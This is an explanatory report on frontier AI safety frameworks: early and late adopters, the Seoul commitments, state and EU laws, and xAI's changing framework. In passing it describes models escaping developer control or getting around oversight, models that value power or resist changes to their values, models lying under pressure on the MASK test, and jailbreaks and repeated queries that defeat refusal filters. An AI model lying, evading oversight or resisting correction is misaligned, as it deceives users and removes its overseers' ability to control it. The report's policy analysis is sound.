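# Legal safety framework duties for AI developers that had no voluntary framework

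## Who had a safety framework before the law required one

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Companies call it by different names, such as responsible scaling policy, preparedness framework and frontier safety framework. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, when no law required it. Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required the largest developers to have one. The European Union, New York and Illinois have passed laws with similar duties.

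Many large developers had published a safety framework before any of these duties applied to them, so the record of voluntary frameworks up to the end of 2025 is the baseline for judging what the laws changed.

### What a safety framework contains

Most frameworks consist of if-then commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a framework as a set of protocols for what a developer will do when its systems reach predefined thresholds. For example, under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if a model can give a person with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, OpenAI will not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At a higher threshold, where a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI requires safeguards even during development, whether or not it plans to release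 the model.

Such a commitment can be more exact than the OpenAI example. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal version drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The developer first states its risk tolerance, which is the probability and severity of harm it will accept. It then chooses one measurable indicator of danger and another of how well its safeguards work. Once the danger indicator passes a set level, the safeguards must reach a matching level. If they cannot, the developer pauses development or deployment until they can.

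Real frameworks are looser. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the concept in 2023 and has since compared the published frameworks. The December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* checks twelve frameworks for nine parts.

| Part of a framework | Frameworks that contain it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
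| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| Rules for updating the framework | 12 |

Each company also chooses which risks to cover. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research are the most common. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, the danger that a model might undermine human control. Cohere wrote its framework around risks to its business customers, so it covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code. Nvidia lists unlawful discrimination at scale alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

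A capability threshold is the level of model ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards or a decision. Cohere, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Naver have none. Companies use tests to tell whether a model has reached a threshold, but a weak test can make a model look less capable than it is, so seven companies say they will try to bring out everything a model can do before they judge it. The safeguards are security for the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run, and controls on what users can obtain from a released model.

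Companies assign decisions about their frameworks to different people. Under the version of Anthropic's policy in force in late 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board of directors approves them. An internal advisory group at OpenAI approves the threat models behind the company's thresholds. At Microsoft, the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews updates.

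METR's counts show only whether a framework includes a part, not how strong that part is. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in *International AI Safety Report* that developers across the group lack clear methods for defining an acceptable level of risk and for linking a given capability to it. Many thresholds are therefore implicit in the response a company chooses, such as delaying a release, rather than based on measured evidence of harm.

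### The first frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic (2023) announced its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. The commitments in version 1.0 covered only catastrophic risks, which Anthropic defined as large-scale devastation that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model. Its examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

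OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or below. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented the third framework, Google DeepMind's, on May 17, 2024.

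Four days later, on the opening day of an international AI summit in Seoul (May 21, 2024), the UK government announced that it and the Republic of Korea had secured safety commitments from 16 companies, including firms from the United States, Europe, China and the Gulf. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI.

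The companies that signed *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024; text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies) each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, explain how the company chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. It also had to describe what the company would do if a model reached a threshold. In the extreme case, the companies promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

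The commitments let companies withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Companies could also change their approach later if they publicly explained why. The commitments were voluntary, and the text contains no penalty for missing the deadline.

### The rush before the February 2025 deadline

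Few companies published a framework in 2024. Magic, a Californian start-up that builds AI for writing code, published its AGI Readiness Policy in July, although it had not signed the commitments at Seoul. Naver, which had signed them, also published a framework that year. In September, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic as the only companies with a framework. Including Naver, the total at the end of 2024 was five.

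The Paris summit opened on February 10, 2025. Meta published its framework on February 3 and Microsoft on February 8, according to a stored copy of METR's index in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*. On February 7 the UK government added organisations to its page on the commitments, bringing the number of signatories to 20. MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, identified the new signatories as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

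The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve frameworks, including xAI's, which was still a draft. Seven of the twelve were new that year. Two of those seven companies published theirs in the week before the summit, and all seven had something public within weeks of it, which is good evidence that the deadline prompted companies that had not acted before.

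A company could publish a framework without doing everything it had promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the 16 original signatories on February 19 and concluded that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Meta was among the ten, although it had published a framework more than two weeks earlier. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

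METR's December 2025 list has the same twelve companies as its March list, so no further developer joined in those nine months. California enacted SB 53 on September 29, but its duty to publish had not yet taken effect by December. The December count therefore shows how far the industry had come through voluntary promises and a summit deadline, before that duty applied.

### Early adopters, late adopters and two companies in between

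Here, an early adopter is a developer that published a safety framework before the Seoul summit. A late adopter published its first in 2025 or later, under a summit deadline or a law. The table sorts METR's twelve publishers accordingly. The last column counts how many of the nine parts METR found in each company's framework in December 2025.

| Company | First framework | Signed Seoul commitments | Group | Parts (of 9) |
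|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | May 2024 | Early adopter | 9 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | May 2024 | Early adopter | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | May 2024 (as Google) | Early adopter | 9 |
| Magic | July 2024 | February 2025 | Neither | 7 |
| Naver | 2024 | May 2024 | Neither | 5 |
| Meta | February 2025 | May 2024 | Late adopter | 9 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | May 2024 | Late adopter | 9 |
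| Cohere | February 2025 | May 2024 | Late adopter | 4 |
| G42 | By March 2025 | May 2024 | Late adopter | 9 |
| Amazon | By March 2025 | May 2024 | Late adopter | 8 |
| Nvidia | By March 2025 | February 2025 | Late adopter | 5 |
| xAI | Draft by March 2025, final version in August 2025 | May 2024 | Late adopter | 6 |

Magic and Naver fit neither group because they published after Seoul but before 2025. Naver was keeping a promise it made at the summit, but Magic published seven months before it signed anything. Google DeepMind counts as an early adopter because it published four days before the summit. Google signed the commitments that same week, so its framework is weaker evidence of independent initiative than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

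Among the late adopters, Meta, Microsoft and G42 have frameworks with all nine parts, the same as the early adopters, while Cohere's has four. Late adopters did not always publish less complete frameworks, judging only by which parts are present.

The early adopters also kept revising their frameworks. Anthropic issued versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 between October 2024 and May 2025 and version 3.0 in February 2026. OpenAI replaced the beta version of its framework in April 2025. Google DeepMind released version 3.0 in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025) and added a new tier of capability levels in April 2026. As of March 2026, METR's index listed a single version each for Meta and Microsoft, both from February 2025.

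### Three kinds of laggard

Eight of the 20 signatories are missing from METR's list of twelve. The index of documents in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Stelling and colleagues list the same six.

The other two are IBM and Samsung. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, without a framework for managing severe risks, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR calls these "similar documents" in a footnote to its report but does not count them among the twelve. Totals therefore differ between sources. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), for instance, gives eight signatories that had not honoured the commitment, a total that includes IBM and Samsung. None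 of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

The word "laggard" can thus refer to companies in quite different positions:

- Some signed and published late. These are the seven late adopters in the table. They were late compared with Anthropic and OpenAI, but not always late for the deadline, which Meta and Microsoft met. xAI did miss it with its final version, by about six months.
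- Some signed and never published. The six companies on METR's list made a public promise to two governments, and by December 2025 the deadline was ten months behind them.
- Some never signed. Stelling and colleagues name Alibaba and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers of large models that had neither joined the Seoul commitments nor published a framework. They broke no promise, because they had made none.

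A legal duty to publish affects each group differently. The late adopters already had a framework, or at least a draft, by March 2025, about six months before SB 53 became law, so the law did not oblige them to write their first one. It can still change what the document contains, and it obliges a company to follow what it has written. The law could lead a signatory that never published to produce its first framework, if the company is large enough to be covered. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither a framework nor a promise to publish one, so the law's effect on them depends on whether it applies to them at all.

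In the opening findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. It also found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to ensure transparency and protect the public, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardised. The finding names no company. METR's comparison supports the finding on consistency, as some frameworks contain only four of the nine usual parts and others contain all nine. It is harder to establish from the documents alone whether the reporting was sufficient, because that depends on how much the public needs to know.

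The legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, so it did not require them to publish a framework. It noted that their models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that further legislation might then be needed.

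## Which developers the laws cover and what they must publish

SB 53 requires a safety framework only from developers that have used a very large amount of computing power to train a model and have a large annual revenue. New York and Illinois have adopted the same two tests. The European Union sets a lower threshold for computing power and has no revenue test.

### The compute and revenue tests in SB 53

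The compute test is based on the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. In AGORA's copy of the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier model", and the company that trains it is a "frontier developer". A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model and intends to use that much computing power on it, so its duties can begin well before it releases anything.

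Under the revenue test, a frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers must write, follow and publish a frontier AI framework, which is the Act's name for a safety framework.

A frontier developer with less revenue has lighter duties. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a short transparency report listing details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their risk assessments to the transparency report and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

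SB 53's compute total covers the first training run, usually on a very large body of text, and later refinement, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. It also includes the computing power used to make an earlier model that the developer builds on. For example, a company might use 7 × 10^25 operations to train one model and later use 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning to turn it into another. Neither amount reaches the limit alone, but the new model's total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model.

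The Act does not specify whether developers must count the computing power used in abandoned training runs or to generate artificial training data. It also does not state whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must include the original developer's operations in its own count, although the wording would allow that reading.

A developer must include its affiliates' revenue in the revenue test. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same controlling owner. A large corporate group therefore cannot avoid the duty by placing its AI work in a subsidiary with little revenue. An outside investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the developer.

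This rule matters for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which develops the Grok models. xAI merged with the social network X in 2025 and has been part of the rocket and satellite company SpaceX since February 2026. X's revenue from advertising and subscriptions and SpaceX's revenue from launches and satellite internet both count toward the test, so xAI can meet the $500 million threshold even if Grok earns less than that by itself.

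The Act does not specify the date on which two companies must be affiliated, so it is somewhat unclear whether SpaceX's 2025 revenue counted for xAI in 2026. This may matter little in practice, because companies under common control are affiliates even without a merger, and Musk led both companies before they merged. From 2027, the test will use revenue from 2026, when xAI was part of SpaceX for most of the year.

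An independent start-up could train the same model as xAI and still owe no framework until its own revenue passed $500 million.

### Estimating a model's compute

If a developer discloses the size of a model and the amount of training data, anyone can estimate the compute with a common rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which gives the factor of six.

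For example, take a model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25

The result is just under SB 53's limit. If the developer then used another 2 × 10^24 operations for reinforcement learning, only 2% of the original amount, the total would be about 1.01 × 10^26, which is over the limit.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N is the number of active parameters. DeepSeek disclosed that its V3 model has 37 billion active parameters and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the American limit and a third of the European one.

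| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | EU limit (10^25) | US state limit (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Hypothetical mid-sized model | 100 billion | 40 trillion | 2.4 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Hypothetical large model | 500 billion | 33 trillion | 9.9 × 10^25 | Above | Just below |

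DeepSeek-V3 dates from December 2024, so it is a poor guide to the largest models of 2026. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, still placed DeepSeek's latest models below SB 53's limit. A newer model with the same number of active parameters as V3 would have to be trained on about 45 trillion tokens to reach the European limit and about 450 trillion to reach the American one. A developer is more likely to cross either limit by increasing both the model's size and its training data.

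The rule also becomes less reliable as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. During that stage a model generates large numbers of trial answers, and the size of the original training data doesn't show how many. An estimate based only on the first training run can therefore be too low.

### How many developers SB 53 covers

Published estimates of how many companies SB 53 covers differ, and the lowest in recent work is two. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, concluded that in practice the law would cover only xAI and OpenAI. It relied on the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked three models above 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

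Others expect the same tests to cover more companies. *Big tech, meet big oversight*, an article by the law firm McDonald Hopkins, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies the Illinois law is likely to affect. The Illinois Senate Democrats describe the covered companies as developers of advanced models "such as ChatGPT and Claude", which would again include Anthropic. Neither source includes a calculation to show that these companies meet the tests.

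The CSIS figure is best read as a minimum. Epoch AI can place a model above the limit only if there is enough public information for an estimate. Its list has three models from 2025, none from 2026, and none from Anthropic or Google. Missing data is a more likely explanation than a year in which every leading developer trained smaller models. CSIS also says SB 53 applies from January 2027, which is a year late, and cites the two companies' projected revenue, whereas the Act uses revenue from the previous year.

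Outsiders cannot determine from public information which developers SB 53 covers. The Act does not require developers to disclose how much compute they used in their frameworks or transparency reports, and private companies need not publish their revenue. The Act also covers models that a company has only begun to train, which outsiders may not know about, and it does not require California to publish a list of covered companies.

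Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, all late adopters, clearly meet SB 53's revenue threshold, so whether the Act requires them to have a framework depends on their compute. A company may publish a framework that cites the Act as a precaution, even if it is below the compute threshold, so publication alone does not prove that a company exceeds the threshold.

New York and Illinois will make coverage easier to check. Both states require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement, and will publish a list of those that have filed. The list will show which companies consider themselves covered, but a company might be missing because it is below the limits or because it failed to file.

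California may also change its definitions of who is covered. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether others can verify that it does. Any change would require a new law.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says the design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years include which developers to cover and how detailed the frameworks should be. The two choices are connected, since a wider law with weak requirements could add many documents but little information.

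### The four laws compared

The three state laws share most of their wording. The EU imposes a similar duty through its AI Act, and its Code of Practice explains how to comply.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Over 10^25 operations, or designation by the EU |
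| Duty | Write and follow a framework on ten subjects | Same ten subjects, "in detail" | Same ten subjects | Assess and reduce systemic risks; companies that sign the Code adopt a framework |
| Publication | Framework, with redactions allowed | Same | Same | Summary of the framework, where necessary |
| Audit | None | None | Independent audit every year | No audit of compliance, but the Code calls for outside model evaluations, with exceptions |
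| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Filing in 2027; framework and audit on January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

New York's RAISE Act has changed a great deal since the legislature first passed it in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the act before those changes, when it banned the release of models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". That version applied to developers that spent more than $100 million on compute, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

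The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), removes all of this. It repeals the original article and replaces it with one modelled on SB 53. The codified version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives the start date as January 1, 2027.

New York's wording could still make its law stricter than California's. A California framework "describes how" the developer "approaches" each subject, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. The effect will depend on a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which can issue rules and consider further publication requirements, so the state can ask for somewhat more without passing another law. The New York Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly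 in the state.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

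The audit checks whether the developer complies with the Act, including whether it follows its own framework. It does not test whether the framework is strict enough, so a developer with few commitments could pass more easily than one with many.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as using the same regulatory template. A company covered by the New York or Illinois law should already be covered by California's, so the newer laws are unlikely to cause many companies to write their first framework. The newer laws mainly add the public lists, New York's requirement for detail and the Illinois audit.

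The EU covers more models. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to, for example, public health, security or fundamental rights. The EU's AI Office can also designate models below that level as posing systemic risk. In May 2026, CSIS put about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, in addition to the three above 10^26. On those figures, the EU limit covers about six times as many models as the American one.

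The AI Act gives the developers of these systemic-risk models four broad duties, which CSIS lists as model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The detail, including the framework, is in the Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the four duties.

*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in November 2026 that California had proposed stricter rules, with emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI companies.

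### The ten subjects of a California framework

SB 53 limits the required framework to catastrophic risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
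- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

Harm from information already publicly available in a similar form does not count. A framework can therefore comply without covering discrimination or voter manipulation, which some voluntary frameworks include.

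The table below lists the ten subjects the framework must address, each with an invented example of how little a company could write about it.

| Required subject | A very short answer |
|---|---|
| Use of national and international standards and industry best practices | We consult recognised standards when we revise this document. |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how the developer assesses them | A model crosses our threshold if our tests show that it could help a novice make a biological weapon or could carry out a major cyberattack alone. |
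| Measures to reduce the risks found | If a model crosses the threshold, we add filters and train it to refuse dangerous requests. |
| Review of risks and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | The head of safety reviews the test results before either step. |
| Use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards | We use outside evaluators when we consider it useful. |
| Updates to the framework, and when a changed model needs a new report | We review this document every year. The head of safety decides whether a change to a model is substantial. |
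| Security of unreleased model weights | Only authorised staff can access the weights. |
| Response to critical safety incidents | Staff report incidents to the head of safety, who notifies the state. |
| Internal governance | The head of safety makes sure that staff follow this document. |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight | We run the same tests on internal models and monitor what they do. |

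These answers fit on one page and touch on every subject, but it is uncertain whether they would satisfy a court. The Act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", and California's attorney general could argue that a page of general statements contains no protocols. The same argument would be easier to make in New York, where the law includes the phrase "in detail".

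SB 53 does not specify how dangerous a model may be, which tests a developer must run or how well the safeguards must work. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for California lawmakers shortly before the final vote, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection confirms that this was intentional. The committee writes that the bill sets no particular standards and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could comply with the third-party requirement by stating that it uses no third parties.

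Two of the nine parts that METR looks for in voluntary frameworks are conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. Most of those frameworks include each of these, but SB 53 requires neither. A developer must review its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, but it does not have to name any result that would stop the release.

In other respects, SB 53 covers more than METR's list. It requires companies to describe their incident response, their use of outside assessors and the risks from models they use only internally. A late adopter with a thin voluntary framework might therefore have to add several topics without making any firmer commitment about when it would stop.

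SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, to have safety protocols in place before training, and to undergo yearly audits. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 began as a milder bill, and lawmakers narrowed it further in response to opposition. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

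### What each law adds to METR's sample framework

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), last updated on November 18, 2025, shows how a company might meet EU and California requirements with one document. A key sorts its passages into four groups by origin. The first group comes from the specific items that the EU Code requires in a framework or from the AI Act itself, the second from the Code's general requirement that companies describe their processes, and the third from SB 53. The fourth contains example methods and best practices that do not derive directly from these provisions.

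The Code supplies most of the sample. It is the reason for passages on the following matters:

- the points during development at which the company will run quick tests, and why it chose them
- the tiers of risk for each danger, and the safeguards that each tier requires
- how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable
- when the company expects its models to reach higher tiers
- who is responsible for managing risk, and how the company updates the framework.

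METR's example for the first item is a detailed testing schedule. The company runs quick tests each time a model's effective compute doubles during training, after each later training phase, and before giving the model new tools. It does a fuller assessment before putting a model on the market and, with some exceptions, repeats it at least every six months for its most capable model. SB 53 does not require a testing schedule.

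The sample also covers harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A company writing only for California could leave manipulation out.

SB 53's contribution is smaller. The company says it aims to meet or exceed both the Code and SB 53, and a footnote cites SB 53's requirement on standards and best practices as the basis for that sentence. Unlike the August version, the November version has a section on reports about internal use. That section corresponds to SB 53's tenth subject and to a separate duty to send California summaries of internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months. The state keeps those summaries confidential.

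Some of the most exact passages are METR's suggestions and go beyond what either law prescribes. For example, the August version includes a cyberattack threshold that a model reaches when it can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR tells developers that the Code does not prescribe these definitions and that they can choose others. Two companies could therefore follow the same outline and publish thresholds of very different strictness.

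METR says it does not believe the sample would reduce risks to acceptable levels, and that it would not recommend the sample if there were no regulation. It also warns that the sample may not comply fully with either set of rules.

The two regimes also differ in what the public can see. Under the Code, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks where necessary. Under SB 53, a developer must publish the framework itself in a clear and conspicuous place on its website. It may redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. California's publication duty is more useful to outside readers who want to compare companies, even though the EU asks for more content.

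### Penalties and false statements

California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. The state can seek a penalty on four grounds:

- The developer fails to publish or send a compliant document.
- It makes a false or misleading statement that the Act prohibits.
- It fails to report a critical safety incident.
- It fails to follow its own framework.

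Only the attorney general can bring such a case. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue limit, and a far smaller share for the largest companies. The Act does not specify whether a missing framework counts as one violation or a new one each day, which would considerably change the total penalty.

California can fine developers up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois set the same maximum for a first violation and raise it to $3 million for each later one. They also fine large frontier developers $1,000 for each day they operate without the required disclosure statement. Illinois can penalise a developer for failing to have an audit. Neither New York nor Illinois lets private citizens sue under its Act. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever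 is higher. A company with $10 billion in turnover could face an EU fine of up to $300 million.

All three states ban frontier developers, whatever their revenue, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they have carried out and followed their frameworks. The ban is not limited to formal documents, so a statement in a blog post or an interview could break it. It exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

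Smaller frontier developers have to publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid false statements, but the fines in the penalty sections apply only to large frontier developers.

The most important change for a late adopter may be that, under SB 53, a company can be fined for not following its own framework. Before 2026, it risked criticism. The change makes existing promises more reliable, but it also gives companies a reason to write vague ones. A promise to commission two outside evaluations before every release is easy to check, but "We use outside evaluators when we consider it useful" is almost impossible to violate.

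SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year and allows it to revise the framework at any time. After a material change, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The Act does not prohibit changes that weaken the framework, and the company does not need the state's approval.

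## What xAI published before and after the law

xAI's response to the new laws is easier to trace than that of any other late adopter, because four successive versions of its safety framework are public. xAI wrote two of them before SB 53 became law, dated the third two days before the Act took effect, and put the fourth into effect six months later.

| Version | Date | Scale of harm in focus | Numerical limits | Nearest summit or legal date |
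|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Risk Management Framework | February 2025 | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | Placeholders | Paris summit opens, February 10, 2025 |
| Risk Management Framework | August 20, 2025 | Same | Two | EU duties begin, August 2, 2025 |
| Frontier AI Framework | December 30, 2025 | SB 53's definition: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same two | SB 53 takes effect, January 1, 2026 |
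| Frontier AI Framework | June 30, 2026 | No figure | None | EU enforcement begins, August 2, 2026 |

### From the draft to the August 2025 framework

When the Paris summit opened, xAI had only a draft of the framework it had promised at Seoul. xAI (2025) dated that draft February 10 and promised an updated version within three months. The draft applied only to models not yet in development, so it covered none of the Grok models then in use.

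In a second copy of the draft, from February 20, xAI (2025) gave most thresholds as "X%" with an example beside them. The example was 15% for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. According to the draft, expert virologists average 22.1% on the test in their specialities, and the best AI models of January 2025 scored 35.4%. To meet the 15% threshold, a model with that score would have needed safeguards that cut it by more than half. The draft also gave example limits on how strongly a model values power and on how readily it accepts changes to its own values.

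The three months ended on May 10 without a new version. The Midas Project pointed this out, and two articles reported it that week: *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) and *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025). In July, Fortune (2025) criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that leading developers usually publish with a new model. xAI said it had tested the model internally but gave no details.

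xAI (2025) published the finished framework on August 20. It applies to existing models, and it describes one set of safeguards in some detail. Working with outside experts from SecureBio, NIST, RAND and EBRC, xAI identified the critical steps a person would have to take to make a biological or chemical weapon, such as getting around controls on restricted supplies. Filters monitor conversations for these topics and block the answer. For cyberattacks, xAI relied on training its models to refuse clearly criminal requests, because outside tests had found them less capable than a human professional.

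Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the February draft as largely placeholders and the August version as more complete. That is fair, but xAI also removed or softened several commitments between the two:

- In the draft, safeguards were adequate "only if" Grok's test results stayed within the stated thresholds. In August, the use of some safeguards "may depend" on test results.
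- The draft committed xAI to telling law enforcement immediately about an imminent threat of serious harm. In August, xAI "may" do so if it decides that this is warranted.
- The draft promised that qualified outside teams would try to break Grok's safeguards. The August version has no such promise.
- Of the example limits in the draft, only the one on dishonesty survived. xAI kept four of the draft's tests of biological, chemical and cyber ability but set no pass mark for any of them.

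### What the two numerical limits measure

The August framework contains two limits, which xAI calls its "risk acceptance criteria" for deploying a system.

xAI's limit on biology and chemistry requires the system to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in a set that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The set also includes harmless questions. The test measures how well the refusals and filters work, not how much the model knows about weapons.

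A rate just under 5% sounds strict, but a determined user can ask more than once. If each attempt had an independent chance p of getting an answer, the chance of at least one answer in n attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 51% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45. These figures give only a rough idea of what the limit allows, because real attempts are not independent. A filter that blocks a question will probably block a rewording of it, and xAI can suspend a user's account.

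The limit is also an average. If the set has 500 restricted questions, a system that answers 24 of them (4.8%) passes, even if all 24 concern the same step in making a weapon and the filter misses that step every time. xAI has not published the questions in its framework or explained whether the test includes jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat safeguards. Without that information, outsiders cannot judge how hard the limit is to meet.

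The other limit uses MASK, a public honesty test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. For example, a model might say that a product is unsafe when asked directly, then deny it when told to act as the seller. xAI's limit is a dishonesty rate below 50%, so a model that lies in 49% of test cases passes.

A limit of one half on MASK is an easy standard, even though MASK is designed to provoke lies and models lie less often in ordinary use. xAI had used the same figure as an example in its draft. The limit is lenient for a company that says it aims to train Grok to be honest and that uses the system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, to tell Grok not to deceive users.

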